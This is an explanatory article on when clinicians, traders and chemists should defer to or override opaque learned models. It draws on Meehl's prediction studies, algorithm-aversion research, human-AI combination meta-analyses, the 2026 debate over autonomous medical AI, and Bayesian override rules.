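# When Human Experts Should Override Opaque Learned Models in High-Stakes Decisions

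## What it means to defer to an opaque model or override it

An opaque model, or black box, is a model learned from data whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, trading firms use them to forecast prices, and drug companies use them to choose which molecules to make. A trained person usually decides what to do with the output. Deferring means acting on the output without substituting one's own judgement, and overriding means acting against the output after seeing it. In the 1940s, before such models existed, psychologists were already arguing about when to override formulas that a clerk could work out on paper, and much of the present debate still relies on their evidence.

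### Opaque, as opposed to complicated

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for data analysts, applies the term "black box" both to models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary models. Publishing a vendor's secret model solves the problem if the model is a short formula, but not if it is a neural network (a function built from many simple units, joined by numerical weights that training adjusts). A doctor who looked inside a diagnostic system would often find millions of weighted parameters, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) points out, and would understand its reasoning no better than before.

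Ordinary software can be just as large without being opaque in this sense. A national tax program is too big for anyone to hold in their head, but people wrote its rules for reasons, so an accountant can trace a denied credit to a particular income limit. The weights in a neural network weren't written by anyone, so a person could redo every multiplication, get the same score, and still be unable to give the patient's family a reason for it.

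The people who build an opaque model are not much better placed than its users to explain it. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how training produced the network. Even designers with full access to the training process face learning opacity, which they attribute to the dynamics of training. The result is sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and each adjustment feeds back into later ones. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible. Doctors and traders contend with prediction opacity day to day, but learning opacity limits how much they can find out by asking the model's developers.

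Some models are opaque because their developers chose not to build an interpretable one, meaning a model simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes uses instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. A doctor who sees a model's score on a night shift rarely has a say in that choice, because the hospital has already bought the model.

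### Three decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. A hospital model might use a patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the probability that sepsis will develop in the next few hours. A doctor who defers to the model treats patients whose probability is above a set threshold and does not treat the rest. A doctor overrides the model by withholding treatment from a patient above the threshold or by treating one below it.

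A trading firm's model turns recent prices and orders into a signal, such as a 55% probability that a share will rise by tomorrow. The trader defers to the model by placing an order of the size the firm's rules set for that signal. The trader can override the model partly, by halving the order, or fully, by refusing the trade.

In drug discovery, a model might rank ten thousand compounds by their predicted activity against a disease target, but the chemist can afford to synthesize only twenty. Deferring to the model means making the top twenty. The chemist overrides the ranking by skipping the fourth compound because it looks unstable and making the 300th instead.

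A doctor can defer to a model or override it only after seeing its output, so one who started antibiotics an hour before the score appeared has not overridden it. Agreement doesn't prove deference either. If the doctor and the model both favour treatment, the hospital's records look the same whether the doctor examined the patient or simply accepted the recommendation.

### Calibration and the decision threshold

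To turn a score of 10% into a recommendation, the doctor needs to know that the score is an accurate probability, and needs a cut-off for acting on it.

Calibration is the property that, of cases given a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to have the outcome. If a thousand patients score 10%, about a hundred of them should go on to develop sepsis. Anyone with the scores and the outcomes can check this without opening the model, which is a large part of its value when the model is opaque. Developers can also reward calibration directly. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not; lower is better. In a group where a fraction q of people have the outcome, a forecast of p for everyone earns an average score of

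q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest at p = q. The best forecast for the group is therefore its true rate, as Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows on the way to a more general result.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help doctors decide whom to treat, as when it outputs 5% for every patient in a hospital where 5% develop sepsis. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, objected in 1942 to applying any group's rate to one person. He wrote that a delinquent from a group in which 80% reoffend does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later answered that if every patient is unique, the clinician's own experience is worthless too, since it also consists of past patients. Hill's argument is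 stronger, because nobody at the bedside knows all the causes. Doctor and model must both reason from earlier cases, and they can still differ over which cases most resemble the patient.

The cut-off comes from the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability of the outcome. Acting when the outcome was never going to occur is a false alarm, and failing to act when it does occur is a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing, because the costs measure only what a wrong choice loses. Then

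average cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

average cost of not acting = p × cost of a miss

Acting is cheaper when the top line is smaller than the bottom one. Solving for p gives the decision threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting:

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a needless course of treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed case of sepsis does 9. Then t = 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a risk of 10%, treating and waiting both do 0.9 units of harm on average. At 20%, treating does 0.8 and waiting does 1.8. At 5%, treating does 0.95 and waiting does 0.45.

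People find this threshold hard to accept. At a risk of 12% the doctor should treat, although 88% of such patients would never have developed sepsis. Most alarms near the threshold are false by design. A doctor who dismisses one because "this patient probably isn't septic" is not disagreeing with the model, but may be disagreeing with the 1-to-9 weighting of unnecessary treatment against missed sepsis.

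The threshold changes with how bad each kind of error is. For a trader who loses as much from a bad trade as from missing a good one, it is 50%. A chemist for whom missing an active compound is 49 times as bad as a wasted synthesis should make any compound with a better than 2% chance of being active, unless more than twenty qualify, in which case the budget sets the cut-off. The formula also depends on calibration. If only 3% of the patients who score 10% develop sepsis, the average harm is 0.97 from acting on them and 0.27 from waiting. A doctor who knows this from the hospital's records has good grounds to override the model without understanding how it works.

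### Meehl's comparison and the 136 studies

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method an expert weighs the facts in their head, while in the statistical method a formula or table combines them.

One of Meehl's examples came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 studied men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many were favourable. According to Meehl's summary, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success on parole, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51%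 of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists had also set some cases aside as doubtful, while the count covered everyone.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later rejected the exception because the original study's statistics were faulty. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from these results. In nearly all the studies, the predictions were about recovery from psychosis, reoffending or success in training, and there was little information about how good the clinicians were.

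One small study tested overriding directly. Fourteen counselors and a two-variable formula forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students. When counselors knew the formula's forecast before making their own, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so the result is weak evidence.

The larger count comes from a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and four colleagues, which pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl had reported the tally in advance: 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. Recht cites nearly the same shares from the final publication, 46%, 48% and just under 6%, or 63, 65 and 8 studies. In most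 of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less. Their experience and training made hardly any difference to the result. Grove and Meehl were disappointed to find nothing that the eight exceptions had in common, because one aim had been to find the areas where clinicians do better.

Recht thinks the result is close to inevitable once everyone agrees to judge by averages. Two patients with identical data must get identical predictions, and the best prediction for them depends only on how often people with those data have the outcome. A well-made statistical rule estimates that frequency. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the rule, so it equally favors opaque models over unaided experts.

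The 136 studies don't show that experts should never override opaque models. Their methods ranged from a single cut-off on one variable to the artificial intelligence of the day, but the best results came from weighted sums. A counselor using the two-variable grade formula could see what it left out. A doctor usually cannot tell whether a sepsis score already accounts for an unusual fact about the patient. Adjusting the score for that fact could count it twice, but ignoring it may be a serious mistake if the score left it out. Opacity creates this problem, which barely arose with Meehl's formulas.

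Grove and his colleagues' meta-analysis excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to cover every case, because the clinicians might have avoided the hard cases. That was right for a fair comparison, but it leaves another gap, because an expert who can override a model does choose cases. Such an expert may be less accurate than the model overall and still be worth consulting on the few cases where the model has missed a rare, decisive fact (a "broken-leg cue", after an example of Meehl's).

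Recht warns that statistical rules become outdated as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay fixed for decades although they lose their value within years. Simple formulas have this problem too, but a reader can look through the terms and spot one that no longer makes sense. With an opaque model, the decline may be visible only in the outcomes. The chemist faces the problem from the first day, because drug discovery is largely a search for molecules unlike those already tested.

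Meehl left experts one firm obligation, which also applies to opaque models: when a clinician insists that a case is different, someone should count how often that clinician has been right when saying so in the past.

### Two opposite errors

Experts can be too quick to follow a model or too quick to override it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes it as a mental shortcut that replaces critical thinking, and cites early experiments in which faulty advice misled pilots in simulators and radiologists reading scans.

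Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the name and reported five experiments with some 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Before the paid rounds, some participants practised on 15 students and saw their own results, some saw the model's results, some saw both and others saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for the next ten students.

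The model was the better bet in every condition of every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when forecasting for the MBA students, and 90–97% larger on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, and even among those 610 the reluctance was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that could test it. In the first experiment, trust in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Trust in one's own forecasts differed less, at 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after seeing one's own errors, a gap that could easily be chance. Vanity does not fully explain the reluctance,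 because it also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

These participants were mostly students and online workers playing for small sums, and they made one choice that bound them for every round, whereas a doctor can decide whether to override for each patient. The experiments also did not vary how transparent the model was, so they cannot show whether opacity makes aversion worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, which suggests that having the right to override may make experts more willing to accept a model.

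Experienced workers can still override a model when it is right. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury had corporate IT support staff solve problems with and without a learned tool. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with it. The most experienced staff were best equipped to judge the tool's advice but often ignored it when it was correct. In interviews, they said they knew the systems better and had to answer for the consequences.

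Automation bias leads experts to accept wrong outputs, while algorithm aversion leads them to override right ones, which are called false overrides. Experts can't tell which is happening from the number of overrides alone. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 yes-or-no outputs are wrong, and a doctor overrides 10. Overriding the 10 wrong outputs would leave no errors, but overriding 10 right ones would raise the number of errors from 10 to 20.

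## Choosing who decides by default

A hospital that installs a sepsis model has to settle who decides before the first score appears. Its choice sets the default, meaning the decision that stands unless someone acts to change it. If the hospital leaves the decision to the model alone, a score above the threshold triggers antibiotics without anyone's approval. If it leaves the decision to the doctor alone, nobody on the ward sees the score. It can also show the doctor the score and give the doctor the last word, which is the only arrangement in which a doctor can override anything. (Rudin, who opposes opaque models in high-stakes work altogether, would accept a score only from an interpretable one.)

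### A test with three arms

Most trials of a model compare experts who have its advice with experts who don't. That comparison can make the wrong default look right because it doesn't test the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% of the time with a model's advice, so a trial comparing only those two conditions would have supported giving people the advice. But the model alone was right 73% of the time. The same experimenters then had people from the same pool classify pictures of birds, with a model that was also right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the model's advice. On accuracy alone, the model should decide which reviews are fake, and people with its advice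 should classify the birds. Establishing this required testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model's advice on each task.

A hospital can run the same test on its own patients. It takes consecutive real cases, including those with incomplete histories and late laboratory results, so that nobody can pick the ones that suit the model or the doctors. All three arms draw on the same stream of cases, so no arm gets healthier patients. The hospital then compares patient outcomes, such as deaths and loss of kidney function, rather than how sensible the decisions looked to a reviewer. If the model gives no output for some patients, the hospital still includes them in the model's results, along with whatever care they got instead.

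The hospital has to assign patients to the arms at random, because each patient can receive only one course of treatment. Doctors who have used the score may remember how it tends to rate patients when they later work without it, which is a reason to randomize doctors or whole clinics instead. The comparison is easier for a trading firm. It can log the model's order, the order the trader would place unaided and the order the trader places after seeing the model's, and value all three at the next day's close, as long as the orders are too small to move the price. A drug company has to make compounds before it can test them, so comparing three lists of twenty may require it to pay for up to sixty compounds.

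In medicine, the model-alone arm of a trial is the hard one to run because the hospital has to let the model's outputs take effect. An easier design records what the model would have ordered while doctors treat every patient. Researchers can then compare the model's recommendations with the doctors' decisions, but they can't observe the outcome of the model's choice when the doctor did something else.

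### The case for the model alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary-care company that his son Neal runs.

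They write about large language models, which are opaque models that learn from vast amounts of text and write answers to questions. They argue that these models already rival or outperform doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing what guidelines recommend and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as the models improve and doctors who rely on them get out of practice. They also argue that once a model is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it will make the results worse. They think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

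Emanuel explained the mechanism in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. Such a model makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases, so a doctor who caught all 10 would still do net harm by wrongly changing 11 of the other 9,990 outputs, assuming all errors are equally harmful. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes a model far more accurate than those in the essay's evidence. In one study cited in the essay, OpenAI's o3 listed the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). That leaves about 150 wrong first answers for a doctor to catch. Most of the doctors in the study would probably have missed those errors too, but that inference rests on their much lower score, 15.9%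 on a subset of 302 cases, and not on the 99.9% argument.

The main evidence about correction is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

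The average combines gains and losses. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though still much better than people alone (g = 0.74). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, the arrangement most doctors work under. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If they are right, the best default depends on the doctor as well as the model, and a hospital might reasonably choose one default for consultants and another for first-year trainees.

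The size of the loss is uncertain. Each experiment compares the combination with either the person alone or the model alone, whichever scored better. Luck partly determines which that is, so a small loss would appear even if all three were equally good. The same bias applies in experiments where people were stronger than the model, yet the combination gained there, so luck can't explain the whole pattern. A more serious limit is that results varied enormously between experiments. Participants ranged from doctors to online workers, many tasks were more like judging hotel reviews than treating patients on a ward, and the experiments measured scores. A hospital can conclude from the meta-analysis that giving a doctor the last word may reduce accuracy, but not by how much.

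The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI (models that write text or make images). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, and checked samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results came with a measurement of the AI alone, and the rest can't help anyone choose between a model and a doctor who uses it.

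*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, includes three medical studies with all the arms. Each used written cases.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024: diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: choosing treatment and next steps, 5 cases, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
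| McDuff and colleagues, 2025: right diagnosis among ten listed, 302 cases, 20 doctors | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The model alone scored highest each time, which is consistent with the JAMA essay, but how much keeping the doctor lowered the score varied widely. In the 2024 study, doctors who had the model gained only 2 of the 18 points that separated them from it, which suggests that they made little use of its answers. In the 2025 study of treatment decisions, they gained nearly all of the difference, and the remaining 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much. A hospital with a result like the first might do better to find out why its doctors ignored the model than to remove them from the decision.

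Emanuel and his colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. This result is weaker than their claim, because the teams may have done just as well as the AI.

They offer two reasons why doctors might make a good model's decisions worse. One is algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is loss of skill, which researchers have documented among endoscopists who worked with AI during colonoscopies. But loss of skill counts against both defaults. Doctors who are out of practice are worse at correcting the model, but if the model decided alone by default, they would get no practice at all, and Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack shuts down the computers.

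The essay's precedent is chess. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has the whole board as input, while a medical model has only what someone has typed or measured. The doctor may see that a patient is grey and sweating when no one has entered it. The main issue in the debate with the essay's best-known critic became whether the model can get the facts it needs.

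### The case for the doctor's last word

The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists doctors, and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' clinical decisions and never replace them. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, the association's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte also objected that many of the studies behind the essay were unblinded simulations and that some did not support its thesis.

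The association's own framework, published the same month, makes doctors responsible for weighing evidence and risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. Evidence about accuracy can't refute this argument, because it is about responsibility. The argument is also well founded, since the right decision threshold depends on the patient. The 1-to-9 weighting behind the 10% sepsis threshold may not suit a patient who has nearly died of an allergic reaction to antibiotics, and somebody has to find that out and adjust the threshold. But adjusting the threshold for a patient's values is different from deciding that the risk is really 4% when the model estimates 12%, and the framework gives no reason to think that doctors are good at correcting the model's estimates.

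Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts much more of the essay than the associations do. He had predicted in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". In his reply, he agreed that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he objected that real patients don't arrive with curated facts, because they often don't know which symptoms matter.

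Wachter also warned of what he calls the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but expensive buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors likewise break bad news and help people choose between unpleasant options. The analogy is a good argument for keeping doctors but a weak one for giving them the final say on a diagnosis, because they could still do this other work if a model had the final say.

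Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered Wachter in September, in a reply he published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). Wachter had relied on an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it read a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler pointed out that the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms. One layperson turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache, which the two thought a real sufferer would not have done. This criticism is fair, but a patient may still omit a symptom that seems trivial, so the model has to elicit it with questions.

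Google's AMIE is a language model built to interview patients. In simulated consultations with actors, specialists judged its questioning about the main complaint favourably 97% of the time, against 50% for doctors. The consultations took place by typed chat, which was unfamiliar to the doctors, so some of the gap may be due to the format.

Their better evidence is a study of 461 real visits that Zeltzer and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2025. An AI questioned each patient in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor then saw the patient, with the AI's recommendation available, and made the final recommendation. Physicians who reviewed the visits rated the AI's recommendations higher overall. The AI had gathered its facts from the patients, so the study does answer Wachter's point about curated facts, at least for patients like those in it.

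Those patients had come to a virtual urgent-care service with simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the reviewers were not blinded and that the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything in 21% of cases. A hospital that made the model the default would still need a doctor for those cases.

As a test of who should decide by default, the study compares the model alone with a doctor who can consult it, but it has no arm of doctors working without the model. It also can't distinguish doctors who read the recommendation and rejected it from doctors who never looked. Those who rejected it would need better judgement about overriding, while those who never looked might need only a better on-screen display. Because the reviewers graded recommendations, the study doesn't show whether any patient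 recovered sooner.

Wachter let the reply end the exchange. He expects AI to learn to assemble the facts of a messy case, but he still thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler undervalue what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment.

### Better decisions and unchanged outcomes

The largest trial in the dispute, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Mateen, Denniston, Riley and colleagues, 2026), followed patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. It randomized 103 officers to use the electronic record with or without a language model. The model read each note as the officer typed it, compared it with national guidelines and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The officer decided how to respond. In an example from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study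 of the same tool, a red signal led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which officers had the model found that those with it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. ReachMD reports that it occurred in 2.2% of visits with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference well within chance.

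This does not prove that the advice had no effect on health. With about 4,850 patients in each arm, a 2% failure rate means roughly 100 failures per arm. A rough calculation that ignores the grouping of patients by officer puts the true difference anywhere from 0.4 points in favour of the model to 0.8 points against it. The model could therefore have prevented a fifth of failures, or caused many more, without the trial detecting it. A trial would need about 17,000 patients per arm, or more than 50,000 across three arms, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of, say, better treatment for high blood pressure.

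In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji bases his objection to the JAMA essay mainly on the Kenya trial, in which the process improved but the outcome did not. He argues that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable processes and have learned that this often fails to improve care. Many studies cited as evidence that AI outperforms doctors measure a process, such as gathering information or following a guideline, and much of that evidence comes from simulated patients. Ranji wants real-world comparisons of outcomes, safety and patients' experience before anyone replaces doctors or doctor-AI teams with AI alone.

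Emanuel largely concedes the gap in the evidence. He told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, and that AI is kept out of those situations by a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. He also wants better figures on doctors' mistakes, since nobody knows exactly how often they misdiagnose. In their reply to Wachter, he and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Asking for better figures is reasonable, because relying on doctors alone is also a default, and hospitals adopted it without a trial.

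The Kenyan result doesn't count directly against the essay, because no patient in the trial received care from the model alone. Nothing in the result shows that the officers ignored good advice, though a defender of the model could blame them for doing so. But Ranji needs only the narrower point that better-rated decisions can leave patients no healthier, which the trial illustrates well. The same caution applies to the urgent-care study, where the AI's better ratings would matter much less if most patients were going to recover whatever anyone prescribed.

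Together, the studies compare every pair of the three defaults on real cases, but they can't be used to rank the defaults because they differ in models, clinicians, illnesses and measures of success. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that on 76 real emergency cases, OpenAI's o1 reached the exact diagnosis or a close one 67.1% of the time, against 55.3% for a doctor. In the urgent-care study, a model did better than doctors who could consult it. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians did about as well with a model as without one.

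Until a hospital has results from its own three-arm test, the easiest default to defend is letting the doctor decide with the model's advice. People with AI generally score better than people alone, and the Kenyan trial found no clear sign of harm. But if the model alone would have done better, that default may lead to avoidable deaths, which is a strong reason to run the test. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes two scales from Wachter's book, feasibility and risk, which suggest where a model-alone arm should start. A urinary infection in an otherwise healthy adult is a sensible first case, since the model can ask most of the relevant questions and a mistake usually shows within days, while there is time to correct it. Chest pain in an emergency room should come much later.

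## Working out when an override pays

A doctor who can override a model still has to decide when to do so. In Meehl's example of a good occasion, a model gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and then a friend learns that the person is in hospital with a leg in a cast. The model has no variable for broken legs, so anyone who sticks to its forecast will almost certainly be wrong. Rare, decisive facts that a model misses are called broken-leg cues after this example.

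Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* retells the broken-leg example and warns that people think they see broken legs too often, so they interfere too much. In freestyle chess, where players may consult programs during the game, some grandmasters have failed badly because they were overconfident and overruled stronger software. The best freestyle players overrule it only a handful of times a game. To be as selective, a doctor needs some idea of how strong a cue must be to justify an override.

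### The rule for one case

An expert's private information means the relevant facts that the expert has and the model does not. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives it as one explanation for why people still make most high-stakes predictions 70 years after Meehl's book.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong such a fact is. It is the share of people with the outcome who show the cue, divided by the share of people without the outcome who show it. To combine the ratio with a model's probability p, the expert converts p to odds, p/(1 − p). A 4% risk is odds of 4 to 96, or 1/24. By Bayes' theorem,

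odds after the cue = model's odds × likelihood ratio

The expert should override the model if the new odds fall on the other side of the decision threshold.

Suppose a patient has a sepsis score of 4%, below the 10% threshold for treatment, so deferring to the model means waiting. His daughter tells the doctor that he has been confused since breakfast, which nobody has entered in the record. If confusion is five times as common in patients who are developing sepsis as in those who aren't, the odds of sepsis rise from 1/24 to 5/24, a probability of about 17%. The doctor should override the model and treat him, because treating does 0.83 units of harm on average and waiting does 1.55, using the earlier values of 1 unit for needless treatment and 9 for a missed case.

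Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients who score 4%, 40 develop sepsis and 960 don't. If half of the 40 and a tenth of the 960 are confused, there are 20 confused patients who develop sepsis and 96 who don't. So 20 of the 116 confused patients, or 17%, develop sepsis.

Dividing the threshold odds by the model's odds gives the likelihood ratio a cue must exceed to justify an override. The 10% threshold is odds of 1/9, so a patient who scores 4% needs a cue with a ratio above 2.7. The ratio must exceed 11 at a score of 1% and 111 at 0.1%. A broken leg is easily strong enough. If lying in hospital with a cast is a thousand times as common among people who stay away from the cinema as among those who go, the 90% forecast of a cinema visit drops below 1%. A vague sense that a patient looks unwell will rarely justify treating someone who scores 0.1%.

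People can easily consider only half of the ratio. A doctor may remember the septic patients who were confused and forget the confused patients who were fine, although the ratio depends equally on both. People also misjudge when their own knowledge matters. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable.

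### Counting the same evidence twice

The ratio of 5 is right only if the score doesn't already reflect some of the same evidence as the confusion. Low blood pressure can cause confusion, and the sepsis model uses blood pressure. Among patients with similar readings, confusion may then be fairly common even in those without sepsis. If half of the 40 septic patients are confused but so are a quarter of the other 960, the ratio is 2. That gives 20 confused patients with sepsis and 240 without it, so the risk is 7.7%, and the doctor should defer to the model. A doctor who still multiplies by 5 counts some of the evidence twice, once through the score and once directly.

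An opaque model's list of inputs isn't enough to tell whether it already accounts for confusion, because a model with no entry for confusion can still capture much of the same information from blood pressure and breathing rate. The hospital can estimate the right ratio without opening the model by taking past patients who scored about 4% and comparing how common confusion was among those who developed sepsis and those who didn't. This only works if staff recorded the confusion, and once hospitals record a cue routinely, developers can add it to the model, so the cues that most deserve an override often have the least data behind them.

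Traders can make the same mistake. A trader who hears a takeover rumour may double an order that the model already favours, even though the rumour has already raised the price and the model has used that rise in its forecast.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this error "correlation neglect" in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, a person treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both draw on some of the same evidence. The net benefit of the advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from using it badly. This benefit depends on overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. When overlap is low, the advice helps even a person who counts the shared evidence twice. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only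 a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, either the person or the AI should decide alone. If the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, so a doctor who never learns to allow for the overlap will eventually do worse than the AI alone.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored how far these depended on information they already had. Correcting only the first error might make their decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that when an AI is weak and mostly redundant, people who double count the shared information can do better by trusting the AI less than its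 accuracy warrants, because low trust limits the resulting error. A hospital that trains its doctors to trust a model more should therefore also teach them which of their own observations the model's score already reflects.

### The rule for a policy

Doctors seldom know a likelihood ratio precisely, so a hospital also needs to know whether their overrides help overall. Let a be the model's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the doctors catch, and f the share of its right answers that they overturn. Suppose that there are only two options, so that overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, and that all errors are equally costly. Overriding then helps when

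d(1 − a) > f·a

The left side is the fraction of all cases in which the doctors correct an error, and the right side is the fraction in which they overturn a correct answer. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases when doctors catch 40% of the errors and overturn 3% of the correct answers.

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Change in correct decisions | Break-even f |
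|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60 | 25.5 | +34.5 | 7.1% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | −8.5 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | −25.7 | 0.4% |

The doctors are equally skilled in every row, but their overrides go from useful to harmful as the model improves. The switch happens when the model's accuracy passes d/(d + f), here 93%. In practice d may also fall, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. A hospital that upgrades its model should therefore not assume that its old override policy still helps.

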